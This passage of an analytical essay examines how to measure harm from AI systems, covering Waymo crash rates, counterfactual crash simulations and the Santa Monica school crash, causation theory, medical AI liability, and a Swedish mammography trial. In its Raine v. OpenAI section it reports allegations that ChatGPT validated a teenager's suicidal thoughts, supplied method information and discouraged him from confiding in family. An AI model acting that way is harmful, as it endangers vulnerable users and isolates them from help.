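| San Francisco, January 2025 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Tempe, September 2025 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Dallas, August 2026 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

If there have been no other deaths, the death tally has doubled to 0.97. Waymo had driven at least 271.3 million miles by then, so the rate is at most 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles. The US average is about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, though that includes freeways and country roads.

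Koopman judged the 2025 tally "roughly comparable" to a human driver's because he compared 0.47 with a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7. But 0.63 is the probability that a human driver would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles. The expected number of fatal crashes over that distance is one, which is a better comparison for 0.47. Koopman was right that there was too little data for much confidence either way.

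The choice of counting method can reverse the result. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than the average American driver's. He divided 127 million miles by two deaths to get one death per 64 million miles, compared with one per 80 million for the country. But he counted both deaths fully against Waymo, while the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. With Koopman's shares, Waymo's rate is one death per 270 million miles.

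Counting whole crashes is also fair, as long as the benchmark does the same. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets, or about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two known fatal crashes by June 2026. At the human rate, there would be two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time by chance, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

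Counting whole crashes is also better for estimating how much harm a fleet prevents while it is small, because a robotaxi that avoids a crash with a human driver prevents the whole crash, not half of it. Koopman's shares work better for dividing a country's road deaths among fleets without counting any death twice.

### Would a faultless driver still be hit?

A reader replied to Koopman that even a perfect driver would be involved in some fatal crashes, because other people would still hit it. The reader put the perfect driver's rate at about half the US average, or 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, none of them its fault. By that estimate, Waymo's rate of 0.47 was much closer to a perfect driver's than to an average driver's.

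The reply is right that zero is an unreasonable target, but half is probably too high. Half would be correct if every death came from a crash between two vehicles with one driver to blame. But many people die in single-vehicle crashes, and a perfect driver would avoid most of those. If single-vehicle crashes caused half of all deaths, the perfect driver's rate would be closer to 0.3.

A driver who leaves an escape route or notices a speeding car early can avoid some crashes that would have been someone else's fault. So it makes sense to compare how often a fleet's cars get hit with how often human drivers do, without assuming that a crash was unavoidable because the car wasn't at fault.

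Koopman's shares don't show how Waymo's cars did in this respect, because Waymo's tally would still be 0.97 if its cars had caused all three crashes.

### What a rate can't show about one crash

On July 26, 2026, a car hit a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo vehicle. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported that the woman was in critical condition. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* says both riders in the Waymo reported injuries and one went to the hospital.

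Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole crash, so this would probably count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo, even though the car hit the woman before it reached the Waymo. That is fair when comparing rates, because the human benchmark follows the same rule. But the crash would be recorded the same way whether the Waymo had three seconds to move out of the way or none.

The 841 fewer injury crashes are also a net figure. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 and Waymo had 182, but a human driver might have avoided some of those 182. If a human would have avoided 50 of them, Waymo prevented 891 crashes and added 50. At the extremes, it prevented 841 and added none, or prevented all 1,023 and added 182. The crash rates are the same in each case, and we can't use them to identify anyone Waymo saved or hurt.

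Reading individual crash reports helps a little in judging whether a human driver would have avoided the crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. In 24, someone ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver could have done little to avoid being hit. In six others, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. A human driver might have yielded in the same way, or slowed earlier and given the driver behind more warning. To find out, an investigator would have to reconstruct the crash with a different driver in the Waymo's place.

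## Testing whether another driver would have avoided the harm

In a counterfactual simulation, engineers rebuild a crash on a computer, replace one of the drivers and run it again. Waymo has used this method to estimate how its cars would have handled crashes between human drivers, and to argue that a human would have done worse in a crash involving one of its cars.

### How to rerun a crash

1. Reconstruct the crash. Police reports, photographs, witness statements and data recorders show roughly where everyone was and how fast they were moving in the seconds before impact.
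2. Choose whom to replace. Replacing the initiator tests whether the new driver would have started the conflict. Replacing the responder tests how well the new driver would have coped with it.
3. Line up the timing. A driver who keeps to the speed limit would reach the junction later than one who was speeding, and the two cars might miss each other by luck. The analyst therefore moves the new driver's starting point so that the cars would still meet if nobody reacted.
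4. Run the simulation, with the new driver free to brake or steer.
5. Compare the outcomes. If there is still a collision, a statistical model based on past crashes turns its speed and angle into a probability of serious injury.

The analyst can then add up the results:

*injury reduction = 1 − (total serious-injury risk in the reruns / total serious-injury risk in the original crashes)*

Suppose two crashes carried a 40% and a 20% risk of harm. If the new driver avoids the first and cuts the risk in the second to 6%, the summed risk falls from 60 to 6 percentage points, a 90% reduction, even though one of the two collisions still happens.

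### Ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied this method in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs taxis. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Waymo's researchers got records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. The firm didn't know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them.

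The software could only replace the driver of a car or other light vehicle, and the researchers excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes. In some of them they could replace either driver, so there were 91 drivers to replace, one at a time.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | No collision | Less severe collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
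| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the human initiators had run a red light, turned or pulled out in front of someone, or drifted out of their lane. Waymo's software obeys signals and stays in its lane, so it would be expected to avoid these mistakes. The test also can't detect conflicts that only a computer would start, because every crash in the set began with something a human did. Software that brakes needlessly for puffs of steam could still score 100%.

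The responder result is more informative because the software had to deal with somebody else's mistake. Ten of the 39 cases involved a pedestrian, and nine of those pedestrians were crossing outside a crosswalk or against the signal. The simulated car avoided all ten. Uber's test car failed in this kind of situation in Tempe. In the four collisions that were less severe in simulation, someone turned left across the car's path at the last moment. In one, the original driver hit the turning car at 39 mph, with an 11% risk of serious injury, while the simulated Waymo hit it at 13 mph, with a 0.7% risk. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle rear-ended the car.

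Some of the choices in the study made the test harder for Waymo. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. They also assumed that the other road user would never brake or swerve, though real drivers often do. Newer tools can relax that assumption. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which generates test crashes where the other driver brakes harder as the collision gets closer, as people do in real crashes.

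Other choices in the study probably improved Waymo's results. Each reconstruction gives only one version of events, sometimes based on police files with little detail, and the study excludes equipment faults, which other parts of Waymo's safety work cover. The study tested software from February 2021, so its results are a poor guide to how Waymo's cars behave now.

The biggest problem is that the sample includes only crashes in which human driving ended in a death, so almost any substitute driver would look good. Ordinary people would also avoid many of the crashes in a sample made up only of Waymo's failures. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how many deaths Waymo would prevent, and Scanlon and colleagues warn against reading their results as a full estimate of its effect on safety.

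### An attentive driver in the same crashes

Many of the original drivers in Chandler were impaired, according to the police, and others may have been drowsy or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with a tougher reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is always sober and always looking at the danger. The researchers acknowledge that nobody drives like that all the time. SAE International published the study as a conference paper in April 2026, with the same figures as the version Waymo released in 2022.

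NIEON has no fixed reaction time, because people react faster to some dangers than to others. It models a driver who at first expects the other road user to behave normally, then acts once enough evidence to the contrary has built up. Analysts mark when the first surprising sign appears and when the danger is plain. The longer the gap between the two, the longer the modelled driver takes to respond. For example, a car that creeps out of a side road is ambiguous for longer than one that shoots out. Waymo fitted the relationship between this gap and response time to real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road.

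Once NIEON reacts, it brakes about as hard as people do in near-crashes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds. It can also swerve while braking.

Of the 39 responder cases, the researchers excluded the three rear-end strikes that no driver in front could have avoided. In 20 of the other 36, Waymo's software prevented the collision without any emergency maneuver, for instance by slowing early. That left 16 conflicts for comparing emergency reactions.

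| | Collisions avoided, out of 16 | Serious-injury risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 | 84% |

A lead of two collisions is small. If the two drivers were equally good, both of those cases would favor Waymo a quarter of the time. The six cases where NIEON crashed provide stronger evidence. In all of them, Waymo's software either avoided the collision or had a lower risk of serious injury, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the six, NIEON hadn't begun to brake or steer before impact.

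The comparison covers only the emergency, because NIEON takes over from Waymo's software at the start of the conflict, at the same speed and position. In one case, this made NIEON do worse than the human in the original crash. That person had been driving just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at the limit because Waymo's software had been driving at that speed, and it didn't slow down in time.

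In Chandler, this rule probably understates Waymo's advantage because it excludes the 20 collisions that Waymo's software avoided by driving carefully. But the same rule can hide a lack of caution. If a car approaches a hazard too fast, the reference driver does too, so the car only has to brake sooner to do better in the comparison.

Waymo saw a related effect in its own testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers over 13,000 scenarios and describes a software release that slowed in some situations where the previous release had driven past. The new release had more simulated collisions, but the two releases differed by only one collision when compared against the reference driver, because the new behavior also changed the time at which the reference driver started to react.

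### A child near a school in Santa Monica

The most disputed use of a reference driver followed a crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. A Waymo had just dropped off its passenger outside an elementary school and, now empty, turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was doing 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

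Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference a demonstration of its "material safety benefit".

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes posts on X in which some of Waymo's defenders went further, arguing that a human driver would have gravely injured or probably killed the girl. Waymo's own figure doesn't support that, since most pedestrians survive being hit even at 23 mph.

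In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objects that a careful driver would already have been going slower. It is foreseeable that a child might appear from between vehicles at drop-off time, and in Koopman's view a model like NIEON doesn't test whether the car should have been more cautious before she came into view. Waymo's researchers say much the same about what NIEON measures. The company's statement about the crash, however, doesn't mention that the "same situation" includes the speed its car had selected.

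### When the reference driver takes over

Waymo didn't publish the calculation behind the 14 mph, but a rough version shows what it depends on. Suppose the attentive driver takes one second to react, and both cars brake at 8 m/s². At 17 mph, the human's car travels 7.6 m in that second, and slowing to 14 mph takes another 1.2 m, so the girl must have come into view about 8.8 m ahead. Waymo's car would have needed 3.2 m of braking to slow to 6 mph, so it must have started braking about a quarter of a second before the human would have.

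Now let the same human take over earlier and choose a speed:

| When the human takes over | Speed when the girl appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As the girl appears | 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Leaving the 15-mph zone by the school, and stays at 15 | 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph, if she is still in the way |
| Turning into 24th Street, and slows to 10 | 10 mph | Stops about 3 m short |

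On these assumptions, a human driving at 14 mph or less would have stopped in time. With reaction times from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, that threshold stays between about 13 and 15 mph.

The table keeps the car in the same place when the girl appears. The Chandler method would instead start the slower car closer to her, so that it would still hit her if nobody reacted. The 10-mph driver would be about 5 m away and would hit her at about 7 mph, slightly faster than Waymo's car did. This version is unfair to the careful driver, because anyone who had slowed down on entering the street would have been further back, but it shows that caution can't fully make up for slower reactions.

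With its quicker reaction, Waymo's car would have stopped in time from 10 mph in either version. So Waymo is probably right that its car did less harm than an attentive person driving at 17 mph would have done, and Koopman is probably also right that driving more slowly would have prevented the harm altogether.

### What the investigators have found

Neither federal investigation has reached a conclusion. The NTSB published preliminary facts on March 3, 2026, but has not yet determined a probable cause. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) said the report had concluded that the robotaxi "did not behave recklessly", but the NTSB's preliminary account contains no such conclusion. It also doesn't give the speed at impact, so the 6 mph figure still comes only from Waymo.

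The car was under the speed limit when it hit the girl in a 25-mph school zone. But that spot is only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, and the NTSB hasn't said how fast the car was going in the slower zone. It could have obeyed the lower limit, since gentle acceleration would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the distance available.

NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it kept to posted limits. This is closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's. NHTSA first described a child running out from behind one of several double-parked vehicles, whereas the NTSB, working from video, describes a queue at a stop sign. A driver should expect children to get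 out of cars in either case, but a simulation would need to model the correct one, because it affects how early anyone could have seen the child.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query doesn't settle anything about the Santa Monica crash.

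### Average, attentive or careful?

The dispute is largely about which human to put in the car, and there are three main candidates.

| Reference driver | How this driver behaves | Result in Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Sometimes careful, sometimes drunk, tired or on the phone | Anything from stopping in time to hitting her without braking |
| Attentive (NIEON) | Always alert, but inherits the robotaxi's speed | Hits her at about 14 mph |
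| Careful and competent | Alert, and chooses a speed to suit the place | Probably stops, if that speed is about 14 mph or less |

The average driver is the right benchmark for comparing fleet-wide crash rates, because a fleet would replace ordinary drivers. It is a poor benchmark for judging a single crash, because different drivers would have had different outcomes in the same situation, and a company can always point to the worst of them.

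British and international rules compare self-driving vehicles with a careful driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase closely resembles the British test for the offence of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Comparing a vehicle with this driver is therefore partly a test of fault. A robotaxi that does worse than the careful driver has caused extra harm and has probably also driven in a way that a court would call careless in a person.

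The UN regulation on automated lane keeping has a similar standard and provides two mathematical models for working out which crashes such a driver could prevent. One uses thresholds such as the time gap to another vehicle. Both are meant for motorway situations such as another car cutting in, so they can't be used to decide how fast a car should pass a school. They may not be good models of careful drivers on motorways either, a doubt that *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) raises in its subtitle.

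A careful driver is hard to define in advance. *Changing Lanes* points out that two professional drivers might pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong. After a crash, someone can always say that the car should have gone slower, and a company that feared this could keep its cars out of busy places. A demanding standard could also delay robotaxis that are already safer than average, leaving more driving to people who are drunk or tired.

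These worries are reasonable, but they are a weak defense of Waymo in the Santa Monica crash. *Changing Lanes* also notes that the school, the time of day and the children were obvious beforehand. The newsletter suggests setting firm rules in advance for places such as school zones and roadworks. In other places, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would state clearly that a bad outcome doesn't automatically mean fault.

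A newer Waymo model might answer part of Koopman's objection. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, short for "reference driver", which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do, then picks the action with the least surprising and least undesirable predicted outcome. Waymo says ReD can anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict, which NIEON can't.

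The published tests don't yet show this. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in three situations: the car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the lane, and a car at a junction fails to yield. The model was tuned by hand on the first two and run unchanged on the third, and it closely reproduced how people brake and steer, which is a good sign that it will work beyond the cases it was built on. But all three start with another vehicle's sudden move, and none includes a pedestrian. A test more relevant to Santa Monica would measure whether, and by how much, ReD slows down beside a queue of cars outside a school.

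### When two causes are each enough

Replacing one driver can also give a misleading answer when two vehicles do the same harm. Suppose a robotaxi and a van hit a stalled car from opposite sides at the same moment, each hard enough to kill the car's driver. Removing either vehicle would not have saved the driver, so by the but-for test neither caused the death, which is absurd. American courts usually treat both as causes in such cases.

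Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl, who did much to found the modern mathematics of causation, worked out a formal version of that answer in 2005. They describe an event with variables and equations. Here *R* is 1 if the robotaxi hits the car, *V* is 1 if the van does, and *D* is 1 if the driver dies:

*D = 1 if R = 1 or V = 1*

Changing *R* to 0 leaves *D* at 1, so *R* fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows the analyst to change *R* in an altered version of the event, under some restrictions. If the van misses (*V* = 0), whether the driver lives depends on *R*, so the robotaxi is an actual cause. The van is too, by the same reasoning. Without the restrictions, almost anything would count as a cause. Halpern's revised definition from 2015 lets the analyst hold the other variables only at their actual values. Under that definition, the cause is the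 two impacts together, and each vehicle is part of it.

An actual cause need not have made the outcome worse, so harm needs a definition of its own. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed one in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which for a crash means a reference driver. If a higher score means a better outcome, then

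*harm = the larger of 0 and (score with the reference driver − actual score)*

*benefit = the larger of 0 and (actual score − score with the reference driver)*

When we don't know what the reference driver would have done, harm and benefit are averages over the possibilities, given what we know about the event. Benefit minus harm is then the expected counterfactual harm reduction.

A crude way to score the Santa Monica crash is by impact speed, so that hitting the girl at 6 mph scores −6. Compared with NIEON, which scores −14, Waymo's car did no harm and had a benefit of 8. Compared with a careful driver who stops in time, it did a harm of 6 and had no benefit. If the two drivers were equally likely to have been at the wheel instead, the expected harm is 3 and the expected benefit is 4. Reporting only the net benefit of 1 leaves out how much harm the careful driver would have prevented.

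This definition doesn't solve the problem of the stalled car. If a perfect driver replaced the robotaxi's driver, the van would still kill the person in the stalled car, so the robotaxi's measured harm is zero. That is correct if the question is whether replacing the robotaxi's driver alone would have saved a life. But the van's owner could run the same test and also get zero, and together the two results would imply that nobody's driving made any difference to the death. An analyst can catch this by running the simulation a third time with both drivers replaced.

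## Applying the distinction to chatbots and medical AI

A driverless car does harm by hitting someone or making someone else crash. A chatbot or a diagnostic tool only produces words or marks on an image, and a person then decides what to do with them. That person is an obvious target for blame, and their choices also make it harder to measure how much the system contributed to any harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

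Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, the family alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. They also allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

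The family traces this to changes in the instructions OpenAI wrote for its models. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI's filter flagged 377 of Adam's messages, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

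The family calls both these design defects and the lack of warnings "a substantial factor" in Adam's death. They believe warnings would have led his parents to step in. "Substantial factor" is California's usual test for cause. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it normally fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it, so there is still the but-for question of whether Adam would have died anyway.

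That question is much harder to answer here than in a crash. Investigators could work out what Uber's test car in Tempe would have done with different braking rules because they knew its speed and its distance from Elaine Herzberg. Jurors in the Raine case would have to imagine how seven months of Adam's life would have gone if the chatbot had refused to discuss suicide. He might have told someone in his family or gone to another website, and nobody can test what he would have done.

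OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists its defenses as lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company says that his depression and suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, and that he was taking a medication that could worsen them.

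Those facts would matter to a jury, but the chatbot could still have contributed to his death by making an existing illness more dangerous. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't judge for itself.

### Breaking the terms of use

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists three alleged violations: using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for purposes related to self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

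This defense is mostly about fault. A robotaxi company has to follow traffic laws somebody else wrote, but OpenAI wrote the terms it says Adam broke. If a company's terms forbid every harmful use, every harm will involve a breach by the user, whatever the system did.

A breach can still be relevant to cause. If Adam got around safeguards that would otherwise have worked, the claim that the design was defective would be weaker, though the family could answer that safeguards a teenager can get around are part of the defect. The parental permission rule is more like the motorist's expired licence. It matters only if asking for permission would have changed what happened, for instance if his parents would have refused or monitored his chats.

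Under product law, makers are also generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI surely knew that some teenagers use websites without asking their parents.

### What a verdict would show

In February, a judge grouped Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that in October four more private suits were expected to join. No court appears to have ruled yet on what caused Adam's death.

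The case could end in several ways:

| Result | What it would establish about ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| The family wins | A defect or missing warning in one model, GPT-4o, was a substantial factor in one death |
| OpenAI wins on causation | The family didn't prove that a different design would probably have saved Adam |
| OpenAI wins under Section 230 | Nothing, because the law would protect the company even if ChatGPT had contributed |
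| The parties settle | Nothing |

None of these results, nor all the coordinated cases together, would show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less common among its users. People sue over harm, so the cases leave out users the chatbot helped, such as by persuading them to call a helpline.

OpenAI could in theory win every case while its product did a great deal of harm. Suppose a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by half. Of every 150 deaths among them, 100 would have happened anyway and 50 would not. If *RR* is the users' risk divided by what it would have been without the chatbot, the chance that the chatbot made the difference in any one death is roughly

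*(RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3*

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Every family would lose if these statistics were the only evidence, even though the chatbot was responsible for a third of the deaths. Real families also have chat logs, which could make a particular case much stronger or weaker than average.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state can usually win a case about misleading claims without proving what caused any particular death, so verdicts in these suits may be even weaker evidence about rates of harm.

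### Why nobody has a rate for chatbots

Chatbots have no good equivalent of miles driven. Measuring harm per message or per hour can make a chatbot look safer because its design keeps people talking, which increases the number that researchers divide by. If a change doubled the time people spent on a chatbot and harmed 50% more people, harm per hour would fall by 25%. Harm per user avoids this problem, but it counts someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as someone who confides in the chatbot for four hours a day.

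It also isn't clear what the chatbot replaces. A robotaxi trip usually replaces a trip with a human driver. An hour with a chatbot might replace an hour with a friend, a therapist, a search engine or nobody at all, and the estimated harm depends on which of these it is compared with. The Raines compare ChatGPT with an earlier version that refused to discuss self-harm. That comparison makes sense for a claim about defective design, but it wouldn't show whether users are better off with ChatGPT than without it.

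The complaint quotes Altman's estimate, from a September 2025 interview, that about 1,500 people a week who had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT still died. That is close to the number of suicides expected among ChatGPT's users even if it had no effect, though the family treats the estimate as an admission of an epidemic. Roughly 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or about 14,000 a week. According to the plaintiffs' petition to the Superior Court of California, OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, nearly 9% of the world's population. If those users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 1,200 of them would die each week.

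Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because the two groups differ. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people in serious distress have a yearly suicide risk of 100 per 100,000 and everyone else has a risk of 5 per 100,000. Suppose also that distressed people make up 20% of heavy chatbot users but only 5% of non-users, and that the chatbot cuts every user's risk by a tenth.

| | Risk without the chatbot, per 100,000 | Actual risk, per 100,000 |
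|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 24 | 21.6 |
| Non-users | 9.75 | 9.75 |

In this example, heavy users die at more than twice the rate of non-users even though the chatbot is saving lives. The same comparison could just as easily make a chatbot look safer than it is, if the people most at risk were too unwell or too poor to use it.

OpenAI can count how often ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, but not how many people are alive because they called it, because some users would never have acted on their thoughts and others got help from a parent the same evening. The 377 flagged messages show that Adam was in danger, but not what difference ChatGPT's replies made.

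### Why the clinician usually gets the blame

Suppose an AI tool and the radiologist reading the scan both miss a tumor. The patient would naturally sue the radiologist or the hospital. A doctor has to give the care that a competent doctor in the same field would give, and using software doesn't transfer that duty to the software's maker. Makers usually sell these tools as support for a clinician who makes the final decision.

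The claim against the doctor is also easier to prove. Another radiologist can look at the scan and testify that the tumor was visible. To show that the software was defective, the patient would probably need its error rates and evidence that a better design was available. In the US, the maker of a drug or medical device can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Liability may shift toward software makers in the EU, where a new product liability directive expressly covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026.

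For now, the likely target of a claim is the same whichever way things go wrong:

| | The doctor follows the AI | The doctor overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI was right** | The patient benefits, and there is no claim | The patient is harmed, and the AI's advice is evidence against the doctor |
| **The AI was wrong** | The patient is harmed, and the doctor made the decision | The patient is unharmed, and there is no claim |

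Medical AI can contribute to harm without anyone being legally at fault. Suppose a hospital used to have two radiologists read every mammogram, and now uses AI to pick out low-risk ones for a single reader. The AI classifies a woman's scan as low-risk, and the radiologist misses a faint tumor that most competent radiologists would also miss. If the woman sues, she will probably lose. But a second reader might have seen the tumor, so using the AI may have changed the outcome.

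In Sweden the patient might not need to prove fault, because patient insurance pays for many injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided, whether or not anyone was negligent. That specialist is much like a reference driver. But the insurance still deals with one patient at a time, and its payouts don't measure how many other women benefited from the new system.

### The Swedish mammography trial

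A randomized trial can measure this without anyone deciding who was at fault in individual cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

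The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at one screening but diagnosed before the next. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
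| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial avoids the main problems with measuring chatbots. Its equivalent of miles driven is the number of women screened. Women were assigned at random to one kind of screening or the other, so the two groups should have started with nearly the same risk. The follow-up recorded the harm in both groups, including cancers that never led to a legal claim. The trial also tested the AI together with the radiologists who used it, which is what a patient gets.

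Interval cancers are the best measure of harm here, and there were 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so ecancer's claim that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12% is too strong. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. For a group of this size, that range runs from about 33 fewer interval cancers to about 17 more. The trial was designed to check that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed, with an upper limit of 18% worse.

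The interval cancers in the AI group also tended to be less dangerous. For example, 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the standard group. This is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08 by the same approximation as for Waymo's crashes.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but this percentage is a less direct measure of harm. With the same 93 interval cancers as the standard group and 338 cancers found at screening, the AI group would still have reached 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer women being diagnosed later.

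The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although the two groups should have started with about the same number. Some of that gap may be chance. Much of the rest is probably cancers that would have appeared after the two years or would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but treating the second kind harms patients. The trial's later screening rounds should help to tell the two kinds apart.

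Even so, the trial is much better evidence than a maker's statement that no court has found its tool at fault. But like the crash rates, the result is a net figure, and a second radiologist might have caught some of the 82. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital with different equipment can't assume the same result.

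A chatbot company could use part of this design by giving a random half of its users a new version that handles conversations about self-harm differently, provided that nobody knew beforehand which version was safer. With 10 million users in each group and an average suicide risk of 9 per 100,000 a year, each group would have about 900 suicides in a year, enough to measure the ratio of the two groups' suicide rates to within about 10%.

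OpenAI has enough users to measure outcomes, but it usually doesn't learn what happens to them. Someone who stops using their account may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. Researchers would have to either link accounts to death records, which would raise serious privacy problems, or rely on weaker evidence, such as whether users opened a link to a crisis line.

### What counts as an AI incident

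Incident reporting rules also mostly require only some causal link, not fault. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. DLA Piper (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

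On a plain reading, "indirectly" covers cases where a person stands between the system and the harm, such as a doctor who acts on a wrong result. Article 73 of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system's provider to report a death within 10 days of learning of it. A suspected link between the system and the death is enough to require a report, so the provider can't wait for a court ruling.

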